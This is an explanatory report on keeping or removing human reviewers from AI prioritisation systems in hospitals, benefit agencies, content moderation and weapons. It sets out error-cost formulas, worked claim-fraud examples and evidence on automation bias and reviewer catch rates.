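# Human Review of AI Prioritisation: When Removing People Raises the Cost of Errors

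## Where people stand in an AI prioritisation system

An AI prioritisation system sorts through more cases than an organisation can examine at once and marks which should come first, or which need action at all. Hospitals use such systems to flag scans that may show bleeding in the brain, welfare agencies to select benefit claims for investigation, social media companies to find posts that break their rules, and armed forces to suggest targets. A person has usually checked the results before anyone acted on them. Some organisations now remove that person, and the consequences depend a good deal on where in the process that person worked.

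In a prioritisation loop, a system ranks or flags cases, a person or an automated process acts on the ranking, and the results may feed back into the system.

### One case, from data to appeal

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital tool that searches head CT scans for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding), and explain who works with it and who oversees it.

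Suppose a patient comes in after a fall. At the data stage, the scanner produces images and the hospital's records supply the patient's details. A patient whom nobody sends for a scan never enters the system. The tool then highlights suspect regions in the images and gives the scan a score, which is an estimated probability of bleeding. The software may flag the scan if its score is above a fixed threshold, or rank it against all the others waiting. Either way, the scan's place in the queue determines how soon a radiologist opens it. At the review stage, the radiologist reads the images, accepts or overrides the tool's output, and writes a report. The next stage is action, which might be surgery, more tests or discharge. The last stage is appeal, which in a hospital may be no more than a second opinion or a return visit, but in a benefits office is a formal procedure. The hospital may later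 use the confirmed diagnoses to retrain the tool or move the threshold, which affects how the system handles future scans.

An organisation can remove people at any of these points. A hospital could keep every radiologist but drop the nurse who decides which scans are urgent. It could let the tool issue a "normal" report on low-scoring scans and have radiologists read the rest. Or it could leave the clinical work unchanged but stop auditing whether the tool is still accurate. People are still involved in all three cases, so a patient learns very little from a general assurance that "humans are involved".

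In one content moderation case, Meta relied on automation instead of people at two stages. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes an Instagram post, built on false claims about history, that users reported six times. For four of the reports, Meta's systems either found no violation or closed the report automatically, under a policy adopted early in the COVID-19 pandemic to save reviewers' time for high-risk reports. A user then appealed, and Meta's automation closed the appeal as well. Human reviewers had assessed the other two reports and also found no violation, so having a person review a report does not guarantee the right answer.

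### When a low rank becomes a decision

Ranking cases is milder than deciding them only if somebody eventually reviews the whole list. When 1,000 cases arrive each day and a team can review 200, the ranking determines which 800 go unreviewed, whether or not anyone intended that.

The Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Meta funds to rule on its moderation decisions, documented this process in a case about a post targeting a Syrian activist. A Facebook user reported the post three times in February 2023. Meta ranks such reports for human review by signals that include how widely the content is spreading and how severe the suspected violation is, and it closes any report that no one reviews within 48 hours. No one reviewed these reports in time, so the post, which had about 20,000 views, stayed up until the Board selected the case. Meta then reviewed the post and found that it broke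 the company's rules on bullying and harassment. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, discusses a more recent case in which a woman journalist facing harassment had to use her contacts inside Meta to get the content reviewed.

A system that only orders work differs from one whose output triggers an action. If radiologists read every head scan by the end of the day, a tool that reorders their list can delay the diagnosis of a bleed it scored too low, perhaps seriously, but a radiologist still reads the scan. If a low score sends the patient home, no radiologist reads it. A policy can change which kind of system is in use even when the AI stays the same. Meta's 48-hour rule, which is only a few words long, turns a sorting tool into one that disposes of cases. Anyone assessing such a system should ask what happens to a case that no person gets to.

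### Two kinds of error

A prioritisation system can make two kinds of error. A wrong flag, or false positive, is a case that the system selected for action but should not have. A missed case, or false negative, is one that needed action but that the system passed over or ranked too low. The expected number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that need the action.

The counts below are invented. They describe 10,000 head scans, 2 percent of which show bleeding, and a tool that flags 90 percent of the scans with bleeding and 5 percent of the rest.

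| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 (wrong flags) | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 (missed cases) | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool classifies most scans correctly, but 73 percent of its flags are wrong because healthy scans far outnumber the others. If the base rate were 0.2 percent, the same tool would produce 18 correct flags and 499 wrong ones. An accuracy figure that a vendor measured on one population can therefore be a poor guide to how the flags will perform on another.

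Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong flags but more missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. Where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so comparing two designs requires multiplying the number of each kind of error by its harm.

The table also shows that a radiologist who opens only the flagged scans could catch any of the 490 wrong flags but none of the 20 missed cases. Those 20 are among the 9,330 scans in the unreviewed stream, the cases where the system's output takes effect without a person examining them.

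### In the loop, on the loop, and the levels between

The usual labels for a person's position owe much to the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much humans were involved in their actions. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both while supervised by an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does both without human input.

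The same distinction applies to scans and claims. A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, like a radiologist who signs every report. A human on the loop watches the system act on its own and can intervene, like a safety officer who monitors a dashboard while the tool issues reports.

Writers do not use the terms consistently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop more broadly, as an individual involved in a single algorithmic decision, but warns that even this definition is problematic because people affect algorithmic systems in many other ways. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that the White House prohibits US agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Such labels may not guarantee effective supervision. Human Rights Watch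 counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, reasoning that supervision can be so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest, the person does everything, and at the highest, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Levels five to seven matter most here. In the wording that became standard, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. A reviewer who is too busy to respond therefore blocks the action at level five but permits it at level six.

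A single level of automation for a whole system leaves out a lot of detail, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The CT tool that scores scans for a radiologist is highly automated in analysis but hardly at all in action. These models describe designs better than they predict what people will do. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept the criticism that the models may not capture how operators behave in complex systems.

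Parasuraman and colleagues rightly stressed that automation changes the human's job as well as shrinking it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". AI has also created busier supervisory jobs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

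People also do more than check individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human in the loop. Besides correcting errors, these include keeping the service going when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, answering for the outcome, and slowing the process down. An organisation that removes a reviewer because the reviewer corrects few errors may lose several of these functions without having considered them.

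### Why organisations remove people

The most obvious reason people can't check every decision is volume. Meta told its Oversight Board that in October 2021 it was taking 100 million enforcement actions on content every day, according to The Verge Today's *Meta oversight board cross check program report recommendations* (2022). At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take more than 100,000 people working eight-hour days.

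Review also takes time, and waiting does harm. A careful reading doesn't help a patient with a bleed if it comes too late. At Meta, a backlog in the extra-review programme for prominent accounts delayed a decision on nude images of a woman that a footballer had posted in clear violation of the rules. Armed forces also want faster responses, and Human Rights Watch acknowledged that automated weapons need fewer people and expose fewer soldiers to danger.

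Money is another factor. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, reports that Meta has replaced about 50 percent of human moderation on Facebook and Instagram and aims to replace more than 90 percent by late 2026. It lists efficiency and cost savings among the benefits.

The case for removing human review rests on accuracy as well as savings. Two reviewers can reach different answers on the same file, and so can one reviewer on different days. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s that statistical rules could match or beat clinicians' predictions, and later meta-analyses across a range of fields supported him. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output or overlook what it omits, so some checks add delay and correct little. Other checks make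 the results worse, because a reviewer who cannot tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones will overturn some of the good ones. Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, has argued that doctors often will not improve on medical AI. If he is right about a given task, keeping the doctor's veto leaves patients worse off.

### Why others want them kept

The opposing worry is that an automated system can apply the same mistake to every similar case, whereas a careless reviewer makes mistakes one at a time. The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups* reports how a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man got into the database that Meta uses to recognise and remove banned images. The software then flagged the cartoon for removal wherever users posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 percent won, but Meta left the cartoon in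 the database until the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board attributed the original kind of error to human reviewers, and automation then multiplied it.

Some errors also leave nobody in a position to complain. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), from the US digital rights group EFF, cites a Human Rights Watch warning that automated removals may be destroying an unknown amount of evidence of serious crimes. Missed cases can go unnoticed too. In the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, an antisemitic post from November 2025 came down only after a user appealed to the Board and the Board raised it with Meta.

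People understand context that a score may not reflect. In 2012, Human Rights Watch gave the example of a soldier who must tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, which requires some understanding of the other person's intentions. Its claim that no robot could do this was a prediction about weapons that did not yet exist. Its point about responsibility depends less on the state of the technology. If a weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should answer for an unlawful killing. Crootof, Price's co-author, has concluded that autonomous weapons will inevitably make mistakes, with horrific consequences, though their joint article does not settle the matter.

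Few people with this worry want a person to check everything. EFF endorses a principle that allows companies to automate removals, with or without human review, when they have high enough confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has met that condition. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of how accurately its reviewers and automated systems enforce its hate speech rules. Meta offered instead to share the data with the Board confidentially, but the Board said in 2026 that Meta had not yet done so.

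## Calculating what unreviewed errors cost

Removing a reviewer saves salaries and time but lets more errors take effect. To compare these, an organisation has to express both in the same unit, usually money. Harms such as a wrongly stopped benefit or a bleed that nobody sees in time are hard to price, so any figure for them will be rough. A rough figure is still useful because it often shows that one design costs several times as much as another, or that the comparison depends on a number nobody has measured.

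### The error-cost formula

Start with N, the number of outputs that would take effect, such as flags that stop a payment. Multiply it by p, the share of those outputs that are wrong, to get the number of errors. If people review the outputs, they correct some share of the errors, which is the catch rate, c. The remaining share, 1 − c, gets through. Then multiply by L, the average loss from one wrong action:

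error cost = N × p × (1 − c) × L

Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, and each error that gets through costs €500. Then 200 errors get through and cost €100,000. Without reviewers, all 500 errors get through and cost €250,000.

A more accurate system can still produce more errors, because organisations often give it more cases. If the error rate falls by 40 percent while the number of cases doubles, errors rise by 20 percent. Volume also affects the catch rate, as Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on fields such as patent examination, where AI has made it easy to submit more material. A team with fixed hours has less time for each case as the number of cases grows. Naito cites research on patent examiners who were allotted fewer hours per application after promotion. They searched less and granted more patents,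 which were less valid on average.

Under this formula, reviewers find N × p × c errors, and N × p × (1 − c) go unseen. If reviewers start making fewer corrections, the system may have improved, or they may have stopped looking carefully.

The calculation must use the error rate among outputs that take effect, which can be much higher than the system's overall error rate. In the earlier example of head scans, most flags were wrong even though the tool classified most scans correctly. The error rate used is an estimate, and a test that finds no errors doesn't prove that it is zero. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 independent cases without a single error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. An error rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 errors in a million outputs.

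The loss per error, L, depends heavily on whose losses count. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 people after travel data suggested that they had left the country. About 14,000 of them were eligible, but by April 2026 HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). An agency that counted only its own compensation bill would put L at about 23 pence, which leaves out the harm to families who went without the money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this as a general market failure, in which firms that face almost no liability for unverified errors cut spending on verification towards the minimum feasible. The formula for deciding whether a review is justified should therefore include losses to people outside the organisation.

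### When a review pays

Reviews cost money, and reviewers also make mistakes. Let k be the cost of one review, r the rate at which reviewers overturn correct outputs, and M the loss from each such reversal.

Without a review, the expected loss on each output is p × L. With a review, the organisation pays k whether the output is right or wrong. It still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost p × (1 − c) × L on average, and it now also bears the correct outputs that the reviewer overturns, which cost (1 − p) × r × M. Review is cheaper if

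k + p·(1 − c)·L + (1 − p)·r·M < p·L

and moving the missed errors to the right-hand side leaves

p·c·L > k + (1 − p)·r·M

The left side is the harm an average review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the harm it introduces. As a system improves and p falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, because the reviewer spends more time on correct outputs and has more chances to make them wrong. A review that was once worthwhile can therefore stop being worthwhile, even though the reviewer is as good as ever.

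*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* derives a simpler version, which assumes that a reviewed item has a fixed chance of still being wrong. In the notation used here, review is worthwhile only if p is greater than that chance plus k/L. If 2 percent of items are still wrong after review and a review costs 1 percent of the loss from an error, review is worthwhile only if the system is wrong more than 3 percent of the time. This version is easier to use, but it doesn't distinguish the errors that reviewers miss from those they create, which may do very different amounts of harm.

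In emergency triage, for example, sending home someone who needs urgent care is usually much worse than sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) estimates how language models make this trade-off by asking a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and then, in a separate query, for a recommendation. A cost ratio of ten means that the model behaves as though a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. At that ratio, referring anyone whose probability of needing emergency care is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent, minimises the expected loss. If a tool's outputs send patients home, L is the loss from a missed emergency and M is the loss from a needless visit, so an overcautious reviewer does fairly little damage. L and M change places if the outputs send patients to hospital, and a reviewer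 who overturns correct referrals can then do a great deal of damage.

Because the two losses differ, accuracy is also a poor substitute for cost. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They show that sending cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their test, the reviewer had to be right about 93 percent of the time, so one who was right 90 percent of the time would have lowered accuracy. Whether a review lowers cost also depends on which error it could prevent. In their illustrative scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. With a perfect reviewer, checking a "safe" prediction lowers the expected cost if its chance of being wrong is over 1 percent, but checking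 a "warm" prediction does so only if that chance is over 33 percent.

The cost of a review depends on what the reviewer has to do. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated reviews for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, in which an AI tool flags possible mistakes in caseworkers' decisions and an experienced reviewer checks each flag before the state pays. He assumed that a check takes 5 minutes at $40 an hour, or about $3.30, that 80 percent of flags point to real errors, and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they check. Without flags, he assumed, reviewers would need 10 minutes for each part of a case and have a 50 percent chance of correcting the errors in it. What the reviewer sees therefore affects both k and c. Nobody has yet shown that AI can find these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes.

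SNAP also shows that the loss per error can vary. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more must pay at least 5 percent of its benefit costs. Errors that push a state's rate up to 6 percent can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, while the same errors in a state well below that threshold bring no penalty. In the simulation, the reviews needed to get below 6 percent generally cost far less than even the lowest penalty.

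The effort of checking varies with the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worthwhile even if people check everything it produces, provided that checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as when software copies fields from a form. The tool isn't worthwhile where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the cost of redoing a task after someone detects an error. Subtracting that cost from L on the left side of the rule above accounts for it.

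An organisation can also solve the rule for the review cost to find the most it should pay for review. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) does this for designs in which people see only the ambiguous cases. It assigns separate costs to wrong flags and missed cases and weights them by the base rate.

### A million benefit claims

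Suppose, for illustration, that an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, are fraudulent. Its system flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 1 percent of the 990,000 genuine ones, which is 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones. It also misses 1,000 fraudulent claims, so it misjudges 10,900 claims in all, or about 1.1 percent. The system is therefore nearly 99 percent accurate, but more than half of the claims it flags are genuine.

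Suppose that each flag suspends payment and that a wrong suspension costs €2,000, counting the claimant's losses as well as the agency's. Without review, the 9,900 wrong suspensions cost €19.8m. Having investigators check all 18,900 flags before they take effect, at €50 each, costs €945,000. With a catch rate of 80 percent, 1,980 wrong suspensions remain and the total cost, including review, is about €4.9m. With a catch rate of 20 percent, 7,920 remain and the total is about €16.8m.

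Review saves money in both cases. It would do so at any catch rate above about 5 percent, because so many of the flags are wrong and €50 is much less than €2,000. Saving money therefore doesn't show that the review is good. The agency with the 20 percent catch rate can truthfully report that a person checks every suspension and that the checks save money, while nearly 8,000 people still lose their payments by mistake.

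These totals assume that r is zero, meaning that investigators never release a real fraud. If they instead wrongly clear 10 percent of the right flags, and each fraud they let through costs €4,000, each total rises by €3.6m. At an 80 percent catch rate, the total becomes about €8.5m, still far below the €19.8m cost without review. At 20 percent, it becomes about €20.4m, so the agency would be better off with no review, even though the reviewers make the system more accurate by correcting 1,980 wrong flags and wrongly clearing only 900 right ones.

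The base rate matters even more, because the system's benefit falls in proportion to it while the harm to genuine claimants hardly changes. If only 0.1 percent of claims were fraudulent, the system would still wrongly flag 9,990 genuine claims, at a cost of nearly €20m, but it would find only 900 frauds, worth €3.6m at €4,000 each. The agency would do better to switch the system off than to run it unreviewed. Even reviewers with an 80 percent catch rate would leave it with costs of about €4.5m, more than the frauds are worth. At the original 1 percent, the system stops frauds worth €36m, so running it makes sense on these figures.

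Real rates of fraud and error are often low. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) puts benefit fraud at 2.2 percent, and HMRC estimates fraud and error in Child Benefit at 2.0 percent of spending. An agency can't put these figures straight into the calculation, because the share of spending can differ from the share of claims. If 2.2 percent of the million claims were fraudulent, about a third of the flags would be wrong.

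### How a better system can cost more

Suppose the agency buys a better system that finds the same 9,000 frauds but makes only 990 wrong flags, a tenth as many as before. The agency then dismisses its investigators and lets every flag suspend payment automatically. The 990 wrong suspensions cost €1.98m, about twice the €945,000 the agency would spend if it kept the weaker system and had investigators check all 18,900 flags and correct every wrong one.

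The two designs cost the same when each wrong suspension costs about €955 (€945,000 divided by 990 wrong suspensions). Above that figure, the weaker system with perfect reviewers is cheaper than the better system without reviewers.

This comparison assumes that the two systems cost the same to buy and run, every wrong suspension does the same harm, investigators never release a real fraud, and claimants lose nothing while they wait for a check. The most fragile assumption is that investigators catch every wrong flag. If each wrong suspension costs €2,000, they would have to catch about 95 percent of wrong flags for the weaker system to stay cheaper. At 90 percent, they would let through 990 wrong suspensions, the same number as the better system, and the agency would also have to pay for the reviews. Below 90 percent, the weaker system is more expensive however much a wrong suspension costs.

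The agency could also have kept its investigators and bought the better system. The table gives the total cost of each combination, again with r at zero.

| | No review | Catch rate 20% | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system (18,900 flags, 9,900 wrong) | €19.8m | €16.8m | €4.9m | €0.95m |
| Better system (9,990 flags, 990 wrong) | €1.98m | €2.08m | €0.90m | €0.50m |

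The better system costs less than half as much with investigators who catch 80 percent of errors as it does without them. But the catch rate above which review saves more than it costs has also risen, from about 5 percent to about 25 percent, so reviewers who catch 20 percent of errors no longer save enough to cover their cost. Buying a better system and removing the reviewers are separate decisions, and an agency that makes both at once may attribute the savings to the wrong one.

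The consequence of a flag can matter as much as its error rate. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for staff to review and decide. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error. When a flag leads to a review, a high share of wrong flags means many intrusive and unnecessary questions. If the same flag stopped the payment, L would be much larger and the same share of wrong flags could be intolerable.

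### Losses that the simple formula leaves out

**Delay.** Checking a claim makes a genuine claimant wait, and the reviewer's wages don't include the cost of that wait. Chohlas-Wood warns that checks before payment could slow approvals and lead to burdensome requests for documents, effects that his simulation doesn't measure. Time spent on one case also delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore includes the cost of waiting in the review decision, so a draft isn't worth checking if it looks safe enough relative to the cost of delaying other work. A practical way to do the same is to raise k to include the cost of the delay that an average review causes.

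Removing the reviewer doesn't remove all delay, however, because prioritising some cases delays others. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models a queue of brain scans in which two AI tools give priority to patients with a blocked artery or with one type of bleed. Patients with a different type of bleed waited significantly longer as a result, but neither tool's error count includes them.

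The €19.8m in the claims example covers only wrong flags. The system also misses 1,000 frauds, which add €4m at €4,000 each. Reviewing the flags does not reduce this cost, and the agency may never find out about the missed frauds because it investigates only flagged claims.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, examines this problem in financial fraud, where a firm often learns late whether a transaction was fraudulent and its own decisions affect which outcomes it ever learns. Deng proves that a firm cannot determine the current error rate of its automated actions from past records alone. Unless the firm assumes some link between the cases it has audited and those it is deciding now, the same records are compatible with a system that currently makes no errors and with one that is always wrong. The proof concerns an extreme case, but in practice any estimate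 of p depends partly on an assumption about how quickly things change.

Even when an organisation counts its errors, the early figures can be misleading for months. In January 2026, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that payments had resumed for 71 percent of the suspended claimants by the end of December. According to a letter from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), only 8 percent of closed cases had proved ineligible by the end of November, but the figure had risen to 39 percent by late July. HMRC had confirmed most of the eligible claimants first, so an estimate of p from the early cases would have been much too high.

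Some organisations cannot count the people their errors affected. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*, a backlog of forms led New Zealand's welfare ministry to suspend some benefits wrongly. The ministry could not say how many people it had affected or for how long, because the information was in individual client files.

The formula gives an average, which is the same whether errors arrive steadily or all at once. If the 9,900 wrong flags were independent of each other, the number would rarely vary by more than a few hundred between batches of a million claims. Suppose instead that the system usually makes no wrong flags, but in one batch out of ten a fault makes it flag 10 percent of genuine claims. The average is still 9,900 per batch, but in the bad batch 99,000 people lose their payments together, at a cost of €198m. The phone lines and appeals staff that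 could normally correct a mistake in a few days can't cope, so each error does more harm than it would have done by itself, and L rises too.

A reviewer who notices a system repeating a mistake, and has the authority to stop it, may prevent thousands of errors after seeing a handful. But if reviewers rely on the same faulty data as the system, they may approve every error. The same applies when the reviewer is another AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of oversight and liability, identifies a risk that the system producing an output and the one reviewing it may share a base model. It suggests that an auditor could ask a deployer who claims independent review to show that the two systems come from different model families.

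Tests can also miss repeated faults. The figure of 2,995 error-free cases holds only if the cases are independent, and a tester may learn little more from a thousand invoices based on one supplier's template than from a single invoice.

A single gap in the data often concentrates losses on one group. In the Child Benefit exercise, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland could look as though they had never returned. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants under enquiry (90 percent) were eligible, compared with about 61 percent of closed cases overall.

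Concentrating wrong flags on one group is unfair, and it can also make the cost estimate too low. Suppose a wrong suspension costs half of the claimants €500, because they have savings, and the other half €3,500, because they fall behind on rent. The average is €2,000, as in the example. But if 80 percent of wrong flags fall on the poorer half, the average wrong suspension costs €2,900, and the total cost without review is €28.7m instead of €19.8m. An agency should therefore estimate L from the people the system wrongly flags, and calculate the error cost for each group separately.

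**Feedback into later training data.** Uncorrected errors may end up in the data used to train later systems. In HMRC's exercise, people who did not respond to the enquiry had their payments ended, and a record of an ended claim can look the same as a record of a correct flag. Suppose a fifth of the wrongly flagged people in the claims example never contest the decision, and the agency records them as frauds. Its data would then contain 1,980 false frauds alongside 9,000 real ones, and the 1,000 frauds the system missed would appear as honest claims. A new system trained on this data would tend to repeat the same mistakes, and would score well on any test that used the same records. Reviewers who investigate independently of the system can break this cycle, and their corrections have a value that the formula does not assign to any particular case.

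### When removing the reviewer lowers total cost

Removing human review lowers the total cost when p·c·L is smaller than k + (1 − p)·r·M, after allowing as far as possible for the losses above. This is plausibly true of a tool that sorts incoming letters by department. Suppose it sends 0.5 percent of letters to the wrong desk, each mistake costs €2 to fix, and a person would catch 80 percent of them. Checking a letter then saves less than one cent on average, but takes 30 seconds of a clerk's time, which costs 25 cents at €30 an hour. The errors are also easy to reverse, because staff who receive a stray letter will notice it and pass it on.

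Removing human review can also be worthwhile when the stakes are high, if the review comes too late to help or the reviewers are less accurate than the system on the cases they see. The alternative in both situations is to improve the review, and an organisation can use the formula to compare the cost of doing so with the savings.

An agency that removes human review may need to change the system's settings. If a person checks every flag, the agency can flag claims on weak suspicion. If flags suspend payment automatically, and a wrong suspension costs €2,000 while a missed fraud costs €4,000, the cheapest policy is to flag only claims with more than a one-in-three chance of being fraudulent. A fair comparison is between the reviewed system and an unreviewed one that the agency has adjusted to run without review.

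In Yu and colleagues' river test, the model's decisions cost about 0.60 units a day without any review, using a threshold that took account of the unequal costs. An older rule that sent 75 percent of days to an expert cost 1.24, and another that sent 55 percent cost 0.81. A simple rule that sent only the 31 percent of days on which the model was least confident cost 0.42. Only this last rule did better than no review, even though it sent the fewest days to an expert, because it chose them better. The costs are illustrative, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that the ranking would hold elsewhere.

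Removing reviewers usually saves less than their whole wage bill, because people still have to check whether the system works. Deng tested a method that allows automatic decisions only where recent random audits support them. On one set of financial transactions, it automated 84.4 percent of decisions, but people still had 24.1 percent of the work, including audits. On another set, it automated 81.3 percent, and people had 43.1 percent of the work. The audits were simulated and the calculation assumed that fraud patterns were not changing, so a real firm might need more audits.

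The catch rate is often the hardest quantity in the rule to know. An organisation that has estimates of the others can calculate the lowest catch rate at which a review is worth its cost by dividing k + (1 − p)·r·M by p·L. For the better system in the claims example, with r at zero, that rate is 25 percent. If the reviewers are very unlikely to reach the required rate, the review as it stands isn't worth its cost. If it's unclear whether they would reach it, the organisation needs to measure their catch rate before deciding.

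## Measuring whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Reviewing an AI system's output is a detection task, like proofreading, so measuring a reviewer's performance requires both the catch rate, c, and the rate at which they overturn correct outputs, r. A reviewer could achieve a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, or avoid overturning any correct outputs by approving everything.

### What an override rate can show

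Software that logs reviewers' decisions can't tell a good correction from a bad one, so an organisation may know only its override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. If p is again the share of outputs that are wrong, then

override rate = p·c + (1 − p)·r

Very different reviewers can override the same number of outputs. In the invented figures below, three teams each review 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and each team overrides 400.

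| Team | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Catch rate | Overturn rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 50 | 70% | 0.5% | 200 |
| B | 100 | 300 | 20% | 3.2% | 700 |
| C | 20 | 380 | 4% | 4% | 860 |

All three teams agree with the system 96 percent of the time. Team A removes more than half of the errors, while teams B and C leave more errors than the system made by itself. Team C's catch rate equals its overturn rate, as one would expect if it had overturned 400 outputs at random.

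A very low override rate is more informative. Each override corrects at most one error, so the share of errors caught can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If audits find that 5 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 0.5 percent, they catch at most 10 percent of the errors, even if every override is right. Before drawing this conclusion, the organisation should check that both percentages describe the same kind of case. It should also ask whether reviewers missed the errors or noticed them but could do nothing. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection depends on the reviewer's ability, how easy the errors are to spot, and how well the available interventions work.

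### Why reviewers miss errors

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without taking account of evidence against it, as when a caseworker stops a genuine claimant's payment because the system flagged the claim. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed in a scan that the tool scored as normal.

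A related problem is complacency, where people monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described checking the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. This is a reasonable way to save effort when most outputs are right, but it means nobody looks closely at the ones that are wrong.

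Errors are also harder to find when they are rare, even for someone who keeps looking. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A likely reason is that people who almost never find anything get used to answering "nothing there" and stop looking sooner.

The effect complicates the comparison between the two benefit systems, which assumed that investigators' catch rate would be the same for both. About 52 percent of the weaker system's flags were wrong, against 10 percent of the better system's, so investigators who caught 80 percent of the weaker system's errors might catch a smaller share of the better system's. An agency that replaces its system should therefore measure the catch rate again.

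The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial process control. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then depend on a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people find it hard to stay alert for rare events, and an operator who rarely does the work gets little practice at it. As automation becomes more reliable, failures become rarer and operators get even less practice, so people are left with the task they do worst. Her argument applies most directly to operators who watch a process for hours. A claims reviewer who decides a case every few minutes has more to do, although errors may be just as rare.

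### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

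When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors.

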